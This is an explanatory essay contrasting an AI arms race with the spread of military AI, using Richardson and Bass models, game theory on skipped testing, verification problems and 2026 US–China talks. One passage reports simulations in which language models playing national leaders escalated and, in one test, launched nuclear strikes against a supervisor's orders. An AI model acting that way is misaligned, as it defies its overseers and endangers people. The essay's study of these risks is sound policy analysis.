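# How the spread of military AI differs from an arms race, and how each is governed

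## What separates an arms race from the spread of a technology

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces in weapons that select or home in on targets, software that supports decisions, and general-purpose models that soldiers and staff use for military work. Public debate tends to treat two of its problems as a single "AI arms race". One is an actual arms race, in which a few rivals build military AI because the others do. The other is the spread of the technology, as more and more states acquire it because it has become available, affordable and usable, whether or not an enemy has it. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) list the two as separate security concerns in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research study, though their main worry about spread is AI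 in the hands of armed groups.

An arms race and the spread of a technology call for different remedies. Two rivals can end a race by agreeing to stop. That option is not available when dozens of states buy a technology from one another and from civilian firms, so anyone who wants to slow the spread or make it less dangerous has to influence the sellers, the price, or how buyers use the technology.

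### What counts as military AI

No universally agreed definition of AI exists, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the term in its broadest sense, to mean computing techniques that let machines solve problems that once only people could solve, such as interpreting a scene or producing language.

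On that reading, most military AI is not a weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe commanders who use it to plan missions and compare courses of action, and intelligence staff who use it to search satellite images and communications traffic. AI also lets uncrewed vehicles keep working when they lose contact with their operators. Behind the front, it predicts which parts will fail, routes supply convoys, plays the enemy in training exercises, and helps with recruitment and purchasing. Much of this is civilian software that militaries now buy too. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it has uses across most of the economy as well as in war, and it is usually compared to electricity.

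Autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, draw more attention than any other part of military AI. Yet governments disagree about which systems the term covers. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, since a looser definition might include ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, respond that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Counting autonomous weapons requires settling this disagreement first.

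Researchers who want a number therefore count something else, and armed drones are the obvious choice because analysts can observe their transfer. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, records 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. *Rising Demand and Proliferating Supply of Military UAS*, from the think tank CSIS, counts units rather than deals, with 736 drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target, then crash into it) in 2001–2010 and 1,734 in the following decade. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (Cole 2025) counts 48 states that operate large, long-endurance armed drones.

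These figures are useful for tracking drones, but they can overstate or understate the spread of military AI. CNAS counts military drones of any size and capability, so the total can rise even if human pilots fly every one of them remotely. A state could also rebuild its intelligence and planning around AI without buying a drone. Examining the drones themselves reveals little about whether they act autonomously. A UN report on the war in Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting down retreating soldiers, but according to The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?*, it is unclear whether they used their autonomous functions. The article adds that an armed drone with no receiver for remote control can probably, but not certainly, strike on its own. Drone counts are at best a rough proxy for the spread of military AI, because they show who owns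 machines that could carry it.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

People often use "arms race" loosely. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) used a stricter definition to distinguish races from ordinary rearmament and test whether they make disputes between major powers more likely to end in war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) sets out that definition. The rivals must have roughly comparable strength, and their foreign and defence policies must be heavily interdependent, so that each plans with the other in view. Their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the rivalry must drive that growth, rather than domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In a race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about fourteen years at 5 per cent growth, seven years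 at 10 per cent and three years at 25 per cent.

Wallace identified races in the historical record by multiplying the two rivals' growth rates together. In a hypothetical example, two states that each grow at 12 per cent score 144, while a state growing at 20 per cent beside a neighbour growing at 2 per cent scores only 40. The measure can also produce false positives, since a state growing at 40 per cent beside one growing at 4 per cent would score 160, even though only one of them is racing. By this measure, 23 of the 28 disputes that followed a race escalated to war, compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes. The definition has held up better than this result, because later researchers who used other measures and other lists of disputes found a much weaker link between races and war.

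Much military competition doesn't meet Wallace's test for an arms race. Scharre, who judged in 2021 that military AI failed the test on spending, thinks the older idea of the security dilemma fits it better. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own security make others less secure. John Herz named the idea in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave it its standard form in 1978. Charles Glaser pointed out that a state may be right to weaken an opponent's position if that deters an attack. But if the opponent responds, both can end up worse off, spending more for the same balance of power or fighting with more harmful weapons. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

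A security dilemma can arise without a surge in military budgets. The word "rivalry" covers everything from two military staffs watching each other's software projects to a full arms race.

### Proliferation and diffusion

Proliferation is an increase in the number of actors that hold a given weapon or capability. Specialists call this horizontal proliferation when distinguishing it from vertical proliferation, in which states that already hold the weapon enlarge or improve their arsenals. The superpowers' accumulation of warheads during the Cold War was vertical proliferation, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is chiefly meant to prevent the horizontal kind, in which new states acquire nuclear weapons. An arms race between two states that both have a weapon can run for decades without any other actor acquiring it.

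Diffusion is a wider term than "arms race". It means the process by which people and organisations adopt a technology and the ways of using it, through purchase, imitation, civilian markets and organisational change.

The terms "arms race" and "proliferation" suggest different policies. *Reimagining Security*, a 1994 paper by the political scientist David Mutimer, treats "proliferation" as a metaphor and traces its rise as a name for a security problem to what Western governments said and did after the 1991 Gulf War. *The Weapons State* (Mutimer 1999) argues that this language helps define the problem in a way that leads to failing policies. The metaphor implies that a technology will spread by itself unless somebody restrains it, so those who have it should hold it back. Mutimer accordingly finds small groups of supplier states at the foundation of the response. Their main instrument is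 the export control, a law requiring a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. A supplier regime is an arrangement in which exporting states agree to restrict the same items. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which applies to large drones.

"Proliferation" suggests that a technology has an owner who can withhold it. "Diffusion" shifts attention to the recipients, who have to adopt the technology and may do so late or badly. Scharre cites the industrial revolution, when output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but rose 7 per cent in Russia, which was slower to industrialise. The military equivalent is adoption capacity, the ability of armed forces to pay for an innovation and reorganise themselves to use it. This capacity matters more for some systems than for others. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a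 Proliferation Risk*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, divides autonomous weapons into minimum viable products, military off-the-shelf systems and "boutique" systems, which differ widely in sophistication and in what they require of the user.

Governments can control the spread of some parts of military AI more easily than others. A government can refuse to license the sale of a drone, but it has no comparable control over an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, once others have copies.

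### A model of a race

Two small models show the difference precisely. Their numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for real states.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote down the standard model of an arms race. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as a pair of equations:

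dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's level changes. The coefficient k is how strongly that country reacts to its rival's arms, and a is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back, an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constant g is grievance, a standing hostility that would lead the country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

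Suppose two identical rivals start from nothing, with a = 0.2 and g = 1. If k = 0.1, each settles at 10, where reaction adds 1 a year (0.1 × 10), grievance adds another 1, and fatigue takes away 2 (0.2 × 10). If k = 0.3, each reacts three times as strongly. At a level of 10, reaction then adds 3 a year and grievance 1, while fatigue still takes away only 2, so both keep growing, faster and without limit. Each holds about 64 after 20 years and about 191 after 30.

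Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on whether ab, the product of the two fatigue terms, is larger than kl, the product of the two reaction terms. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret this as a contest between self-restraint and mutual fear. They also show that a race can break out even when ab is larger, if the two sides respond too slowly. Intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory building all take time, so each country responds to the arsenal its rival had some time earlier. For the calm pair above, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 5.2 years. With a longer lag, the two levels swing ever more widely around 10 instead of settling there.

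In this model, a country arms less when its rival shows restraint. In the calm case, if the second country holds its arms at 5 instead of 10, the first settles at 7.5. If the second disarms altogether, the first settles at 5, and that remainder comes from grievance, which no concession on arms will remove. In the runaway case, one-sided restraint can be enough to end the race. If the second country alone cuts its reaction from 0.3 to 0.1, ab falls to 0.03, below kl at 0.04, and the two countries settle at high but stable levels of 50 and 30. A confidence-building measure is a step such as notification, a hotline or shared rules of conduct that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its arsenal. It would also work by making each side react less to what it sees.

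Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith finds only limited evidence that stable equations of this type fit real military spending. India and Pakistan were among the better fits from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both went nuclear. The same rising curves can also appear when two countries are not racing each other, either because each country's arms industry pushes up spending for domestic reasons or because both countries are arming against a third.

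### A model of spread

The marketing scholar Frank Bass built the second model to forecast sales, and tested it on eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Applied to states, it runs:

new adopters per year = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

M is the number of states that will eventually adopt, and N is the number that already have, so M − N is the number yet to adopt. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) defines p, the coefficient of innovation, as a constant tendency to adopt regardless of what others have done, and q, the coefficient of imitation, as how much each adoption encourages the next.

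Let p = 0.01, q = 0.4 and M = 100. The values of p and q are ordinary for commercial products. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a chapter in an online marketing textbook, puts average p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and average q between 0.38 and 0.53. At the start there is no one to imitate, and adoption runs at 1 a year (0.01 × 100). At the halfway point, after about nine years, it runs at 10.5 a year (0.21 × 50), with 10 of those due to imitation and 0.5 to independent initiative. The pace then falls because fewer are left to adopt, and it is down to 3.7 a year at 90 adopters. Plotted over time, the total number of adopters forms an S-shaped curve.

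This equation has no term for a rival's arsenal. A rival that already has the technology and stops adding to its stock still counts as one adopter, so N and the curve stay the same. A state that refuses the technology outright lowers M to 99, but this barely changes the pace. With 49 adopters and 50 states yet to adopt, the pace is 10.4 a year instead of 10.5.

In the generalised version of the model that Lilien and colleagues describe, a falling price multiplies the speed of adoption. If every 1 per cent off the price adds 1 per cent to the speed, cutting the price by a fifth raises the pace at the halfway point from 10.5 to 12.6. A lower price can also increase M, the number of eventual adopters, by bringing in states that could not afford the technology before. The model assumes that supply is available, but a lower M can represent limits on supply. If exporters permanently shut out 40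 of the 100 states, M falls to 60, the halfway point comes at 30 adopters, and the pace there is 6.3 at the original price.

| Change | Arms race: level at which the first country settles | Spread: new adopters a year at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.5 |
| Rival holds its arms at 5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Price falls by a fifth | no term for price | 12.6 |
| Suppliers shut out 40 of 100 states | no term for supply | 6.3 |

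*All figures are illustrations.*

The contrast comes from how Richardson and Bass wrote their equations, not from findings about how governments behave. The Bass model also has weaknesses when the buyers are armies. Lilien and colleagues warn that most of the data behind it come from innovations that succeeded, which biases its forecasts towards success. It also counts a first purchase as adoption, though an army that owns a system may still be years from using it well. The most serious problem is that q combines every motive for imitation. It treats a state that copies a distant country's battlefield success the same as one that buys because its enemy did. If most imitation is of the second kind, restraint between rivals would also slow the spread, and the separation in the table would no longer hold.

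People who agree on these definitions still disagree about which problem deserves the effort. Some see rivalry between the leading powers as the main danger and want restraint and confidence-building measures between them. Others expect military AI to spread whatever those powers do, and would focus on making its use safer. Advocates of export controls and supplier regimes think states can still restrict supply, at least of the parts that matter most. A large group of governments and campaigners wants one set of rules to bind every state. These groups disagree partly about facts, namely whether states adopt military AI because their rivals do, how quickly access to it becomes military capability, and whether suppliers can slow its spread. The remaining question is whether a remedy for either the arms race or the spread of the technology makes the other worse.

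## The view that rivalry between leading powers is the main danger

The strongest case for this view is that rivalry can be dangerous even without an arms race in Wallace's sense. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, rejects the arms race label but spends most of *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* on the dangers of a security dilemma between rivals. Each rival may hand more decisions to machines because the other's machines are faster, or field a system before finishing its tests because the other might field one first. The leading powers matter most on this view because they have nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI systems, and their forces meet in contested seas and airspace.

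### Automating to keep pace

Scharre concedes that people and machines together would make better decisions than machines alone, but machines alone are faster. If one side lets its air defences, then its drones, then its targeting software act without waiting for approval, its rival's officers may still make better decisions, but they make them too late. The rival therefore automates as well, and the first side, having lost its lead, looks for something else to automate. In the end neither is faster than the other, and both have less control over their own forces. Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed", using "arms race" as biologists do for predators and prey. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

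This can happen without autonomous weapons. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) points out that software that only gives advice could have the same effect, and an officer with seconds to accept or reject a recommendation is barely in charge. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

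Losing control would matter most in a crisis. Soldiers can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and CNAS argued in 2021 that no AI system could. Today's language models can interpret such an order, but it is uncertain whether they would act on it reliably. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise a 2024 experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played the leaders of countries in a simulation. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 test of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Both experiments used models that developers have since surpassed, and models may behave differently in a simulation than in a real crisis, but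 the results give some reason for caution.

Even a system that works as designed can cause trouble. If a drone fires on a patrol, the other side cannot tell whether a government ordered the attack. If the drone is out of radio contact, its owners cannot recall it after agreeing to a ceasefire. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

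Scharre's main evidence comes from financial markets. Trading programs that buy and sell in milliseconds have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices move sharply before anyone can step in. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading for a set period when a price moves too fast, and which every firm has to obey. States have no regulator above them, so rivals would have to agree on their own circuit breakers.

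The comparison with trading shows that fast programs can interact to produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is weaker evidence that armies will give up control. A slow trading firm loses money every day, whereas major powers rarely fight each other, and Scharre acknowledges that commanders want control over their own forces. Liao expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly, but also says that concrete scenarios of how such a mistake would start or prolong a war are still lacking.

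### Cutting tests to field first

The other danger arises before any fighting, when schedule pressure leads developers to cut testing. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own turbulent air and loses lift, but carried out 33 to save time. In April 2000 an Osprey crashed because of that condition, killing 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in all, and the Defense Department continued the programme.

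The pressure on the Osprey programme came from a funding deadline, not from a rival. The case shows that a rich, professional military will skip tests when it is in a hurry, but it does not show that rivalry creates the hurry. Scharre claims that rivalry would add to existing pressures in organisations that accept accidents as part of the job. Accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020. Slow procurement does not prevent such shortcuts either. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, although the programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment.

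AI makes the problem harder because machine learning fails in unfamiliar ways, and nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology in advance. Even a mistaken fear that the other side is rushing may be enough to start a rush. Scharre's objection to the phrase "arms race" is therefore about more than its definition, because a leader who announces a race gives the other side a reason to skip tests.

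### The testing problem as a game

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each either finish testing a military AI system or cut testing short. The scores here are illustrative. If both finish, each scores 10. A side that fields its system first gains 3, and the side that trails loses 4. A side that cuts testing short expects to lose 2 from accidents in its own forces. It also lowers its rival's score by 1, because a malfunction might start a clash.

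| | B finishes testing | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes testing | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 11 |
| A cuts testing | A 11, B 5 | A 7, B 7 |

A does better by cutting whether B finishes testing (11 rather than 10) or cuts (7 rather than 5). The same holds for B, so both cut and score 7 when they could have scored 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain the other will keep its own.

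If fielding first is worth only 1 instead of 3, a side that cuts testing short alone scores 9. A then prefers to finish testing if B finishes (10 against 9) and to cut it short if B cuts it short (7 against 5). Game theorists call this kind of coordination problem a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Both sides can settle on finishing testing or on cutting it short, depending on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should finish testing if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above two in three.

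More generally, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when both the gain from leading and the loss from trailing exceed the expected harm from a side's own accidents, and a coordination problem when only the loss from trailing does. So it matters whether governments cut corners to get ahead or to avoid falling behind, and whether they estimate the harm from accidents correctly. In the original table, raising the expected harm from 2 to 3.5 turns the dilemma into a coordination problem without any agreement between the rivals.

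Researchers who model AI competition choose different payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents a negotiation over autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites writers who think even the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing makes great-power war and loss of control more likely.

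*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a less hopeful possibility, a game in which two rivals may both do better by being unsafe. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, before counting the risk of ruin. Over the whole game, two safe players can each expect 59, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding ruin. Both are therefore better off being safe only if the risk of ruin is above about 13 per cent. If governments think the risk is lower than that, they will see no reason to negotiate. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real militaries, and whether this game is the right model is also disputed.

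### Remedies for a contest among few parties

When there are only two or three rivals, each knows whom to watch and contact. If they face a coordination problem, they mainly need reassurance, which confidence-building measures can provide. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need something stronger, such as a limit on particular systems, with a good chance of detecting violations and a penalty for them.

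The models for reassurance come from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between warships and provided for regular consultation. CNAS proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Each side would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and a hotline would let officers ask about a drone's behaviour during an incident. Autonomous craft might fire only if fired on first. They could also use lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and some areas could be off-limits to them.

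Several of these ideas have obvious weaknesses. A state can paint false markings on its drones, and it may refuse to keep them out of disputed waters for fear of weakening its claim to those waters. Agreements about encounters have a mixed record. The United States and China signed two, in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents between their ships and aircraft have continued. India and China had agreements covering their disputed border and still clashed there in 2020, though both sides generally avoided firearms, as they had agreed.

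To discourage rushed testing, governments could publish how they test military AI without revealing what the systems can do. In the coordination game, this would make each side more confident that the other is finishing its tests. But, as CNAS acknowledges, teaching a rival to test properly also helps it build weapons that work.

The most specific proposal is for nuclear powers to agree that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision, and perhaps also that no bomber or submarine carrying nuclear weapons may sail or fly without a crew. A serious objection to the first rule is that a government might want an automatic system to retaliate if an enemy killed its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one, called Perimeter. Without such a system, a government that feared this kind of strike might be quicker to launch on a false alarm.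 CNAS replies that cheating would do little harm, since states would mostly sign only if they already kept humans in control. For the same reason, the agreement may change little.

### Why limits are harder to verify

A limit on systems needs some way to check that both sides are complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If we leave out the discount they apply to future payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold when

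[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pV − k

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses when the rival finds out. V is what the new weapon is worth to the cheater compared with being caught, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected penalty, and the right side is the expected gain.

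Suppose S = 10, V = 50 and k = 1. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 4, and the deal holds if the rival would detect an unfinished programme at least a third of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the expected gain rises to 9, and the deal holds only if the rival would detect an unfinished programme at least 87.5 per cent of the time. A weapon that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

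Inspectors can prove compliance when satellites and spies cannot, but they may also discover weaknesses that would help their own side in a war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal must give inspectors enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that their side would do better by using what it has learned to attack or arm than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

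Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships because spies could easily see them under construction. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because they could not verify limits on these without inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. In the 1980s the superpowers banned a class of missiles after negotiators gave up on inspections "anytime, anywhere" and accepted narrower access, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones.

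Military AI is more like the aircraft than the warships. Much of it resembles civilian software, and Fujimoto and Benz argue that inspectors have no physical measurement comparable to those that verified nuclear treaties. Computing power is easier to monitor, because large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US–China agreement to declare every AI training run above a certain size. To check it, inspectors might need to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected and what they are running. That could reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do secret work. AI would also help both sides infer more from the data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a technology that improves monitoring can make arms control harder if it also improves espionage.

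Even with better instruments, a government would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

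Rules for encounters avoid much of this difficulty. Other navies can see whether a drone ship keeps its distance without reading its code.

### US–China dealings in late 2026

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That month, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a dialogue between their governments.

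The two governments went further in Washington in September, when they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

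Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule is much broader than the second. A drone that chooses its own target in a skirmish would break the first but probably not the second, and the race in speed could begin with such small decisions.

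VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in which Xi tells Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but does not mention the military. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has said how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. For now it is a statement of intent, and the public knows its military content only from an American official.

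The United States accepts guardrails as long as they do not threaten its lead over China. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead does not open its work to its rival. Bessent said that competition would not affect the Shenzhen understanding and that American laboratories had to stay ahead, while the administration was tightening its chip controls. Hotlines and human control of nuclear launch are easy to reconcile with this position, but limits on systems are not, particularly if they require inspections. Daley points out that if a lead in AI could bring a lasting advantage, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn the country behind it.

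### Whether rivals would accept restraint

The obvious objection is that states will not restrain themselves when a rival might exploit it, and will break their promises under strain. Recent history supports this. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, so the hotline was unavailable during a dispute, when it would have been most useful. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but contact through it stayed limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

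Those who favour restraint answer that many of their proposals require little trust. CNAS argues that the best rules are ones a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that kills prisoners teaches its enemies to fight to the death, so armies have a selfish reason to accept surrenders. A government could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon, which would give others a reason not to shoot. A state also benefits from finishing its tests, even without a treaty, because it gets weapons that work. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on the hotline and the rules for ships while they were bitter enemies.

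These replies are convincing for accidents and misunderstandings, which neither side wants, but weaker when breaking a rule brings a large advantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain rules when they stopped merchant ships. A submarine had to surface to follow them, which exposed it to attack and gave up the advantage of attacking from underwater. Attempts to regulate submarines failed, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. If letting machines decide proves as valuable in battle as staying submerged was, a promise to keep humans in control could fail in the same way.

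Liao expects governments to reconsider only after a catastrophic error. The Cold War offers mixed evidence for this. The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, but Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* finds it unclear whether later false alarms made governments much more willing to limit their weapons. One came in 1983, when one side's military exercise, Able Archer, looked to the other like preparation for an attack.

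## The view that military AI will spread and should be made safer in use

Many analysts expect most other countries' armies to acquire military AI even if the United States and China agree to limits on their own, because so much of the technology comes from civilian industry. These analysts would focus on how armies test, buy and operate it.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has made the fullest case that military AI will spread. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and contrasts it with missiles and submarines. Unlike a missile, which does one job, the engine was used in lorries, tanks and aircraft. AI can steer a drone, sort intelligence or help a commander coordinate forces, and these tasks often have civilian equivalents.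 The kind of software that tags holiday photographs also tags objects in drone footage for Project Maven, an American military programme. Maven was new when Horowitz wrote, but in early 2026 US forces used it to help identify targets in Iran, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

Software is also easy to copy. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a state that could never afford to train a model may still be able to use one. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, adds that rivals can steal an algorithm, and that they learn something just from knowing it exists, even if they don't know how it works. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have spread to few states, because the technology is expensive, complex and has no civilian use. Horowitz regards stealth as an outlier, uniquely hard to copy among the military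 technologies of the past few centuries.

### Adoption capacity

An army can have a technology and gain little from it. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move forces quickly. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains such differences by the cost of an innovation and the organisational change it requires.

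Cost depends on the unit price, particularly for hardware, and on whether the technology has a commercial basis. Commercial technologies spread faster because firms pay to develop them and then sell or imitate them. For example, demand for fast freight helped dense railway networks spread around the world, which made it hard for any army to keep a lead in railways.

An innovation requires a large organisational change when it alters what a military service regards as its main job, or threatens the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Old organisations find this kind of change hardest, especially if they spend little on experimenting with new ideas.

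Both variables slow the spread of a technology, but they favour different states. High cost favours rich states, which are usually already powerful. The need to reorganise puts the leading power at risk, because it has the most invested in the old way of fighting and may believe it is ahead until it loses. Together, the two variables imply four outcomes.

| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
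|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads fast, and early leads are short (software that sorts drone footage) | Many can buy it but few use it well at first, so flexible newcomers can overtake leading powers (drone swarms) |
| **High cost** | Spreads slowly, mostly to rich states, which extend their lead (stealth aircraft) | Spreads slowest, and the few states that are both rich and flexible gain most (aircraft carriers) |

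AI appears in both columns, so the question of whether "military AI" favours strong or weak states has no single answer. Software that sorts drone footage doesn't change any senior job in an air force. Replacing a small fleet of crewed fighters with cheap swarms, each overseen by one person, would change whom the air force recruits and promotes. Horowitz sees resistance to this kind of change in the American military's decision not to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The US Navy instead bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed fighters.

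### The aircraft carrier

Britain's Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 with HMS *Furious*. It was the best navy in the world at fighting with battleships, so it used carriers to support them, mainly by sending up aircraft to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships and an ocean to cross, treated the carrier as a mobile airfield whose aircraft could attack on their own. The Royal Navy fell behind them in using carriers.

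Only wealthy powers could afford carriers, but money wasn't enough. Launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is very difficult, and a navy doesn't acquire that skill by buying the ship. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had been working on it for two decades and was only beginning to do it well.

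Some simple arithmetic shows how an inventor can lose its lead:

inventor's lead = (rival's wait for the technology + rival's time to reorganise) − inventor's time to reorganise

If a rival gets the technology five years after the inventor, and each then needs ten years to reorganise around it, the inventor keeps a five-year lead. If the inventor is set in its ways and needs twenty years, the rival will be using the technology properly five years before the inventor does. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why reorganisation matters so much in the theory. The sooner the rival gets the technology, the more the outcome depends on who reorganises faster.

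The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about whether a military's culture is open to innovation risk becoming circular, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. Aircraft carriers show that reorganisation matters, but they are an imperfect guide to military AI. Their price alone kept most countries from adopting them, while much of military AI is cheap software.

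### Short leads or lasting ones

In 2018 nobody knew whether the most useful military AI would come from civilian companies or from secret military research, so Horowitz described both possibilities.

If civilian AI can be adapted for military use, countries with advanced economies can follow the leader quickly, and early leads don't last long. Armies end up with systems of similar quality and compete on numbers, or on how well they use what they have. Horowitz's example is the Battle of France in 1940, when both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a better way of fighting with them. The competition would be more like the one among many countries in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century than the space race between two governments.

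If military AI turns out to be specialised, the leading countries would keep their advantage for longer. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious civilian counterpart, and even ordinary image recognition needs protection against hacking and deception before an army can rely on it. Other states would have to steal such systems or reconstruct them from what they could observe. Power would shift among the United States, China and Russia, while most other countries would fall further behind.

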